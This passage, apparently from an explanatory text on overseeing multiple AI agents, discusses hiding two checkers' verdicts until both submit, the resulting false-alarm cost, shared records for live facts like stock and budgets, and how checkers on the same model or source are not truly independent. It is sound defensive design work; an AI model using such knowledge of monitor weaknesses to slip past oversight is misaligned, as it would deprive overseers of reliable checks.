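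Agents can still observe independently while the system links their records. The system can give both checkers the same version of the work and the same task identifier, but hide each verdict until both have submitted one. The overseer then compares the verdicts and investigates if either checker found a fault. This keeps the 1% figure in the example and also prevents one checker from inspecting an outdated version. It requires twice as much checking and produces more false alarms. If each checker wrongly flags 5% of sound work, independently of the other, the overseer has to investigate almost 10% of the sound work.

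The reply is convincing for judgements that can wait, but not for the lamps, because each agent needs to know what the other has sold before it accepts an order. The same is true of a team's common budget. For facts like these, agents need a current shared record, and the overseer needs another way to check that record, such as counting the lamps on the shelf.

Hiding the verdicts also doesn't make the checkers independent if they run on the same model or rely on the same source, such as the label on a backup. A shared record can at least reveal a common source by storing where each entry came from. If ten agents report that the database holds Tuesday's data, the overseer can then see whether they each examined the database or all copied one label.
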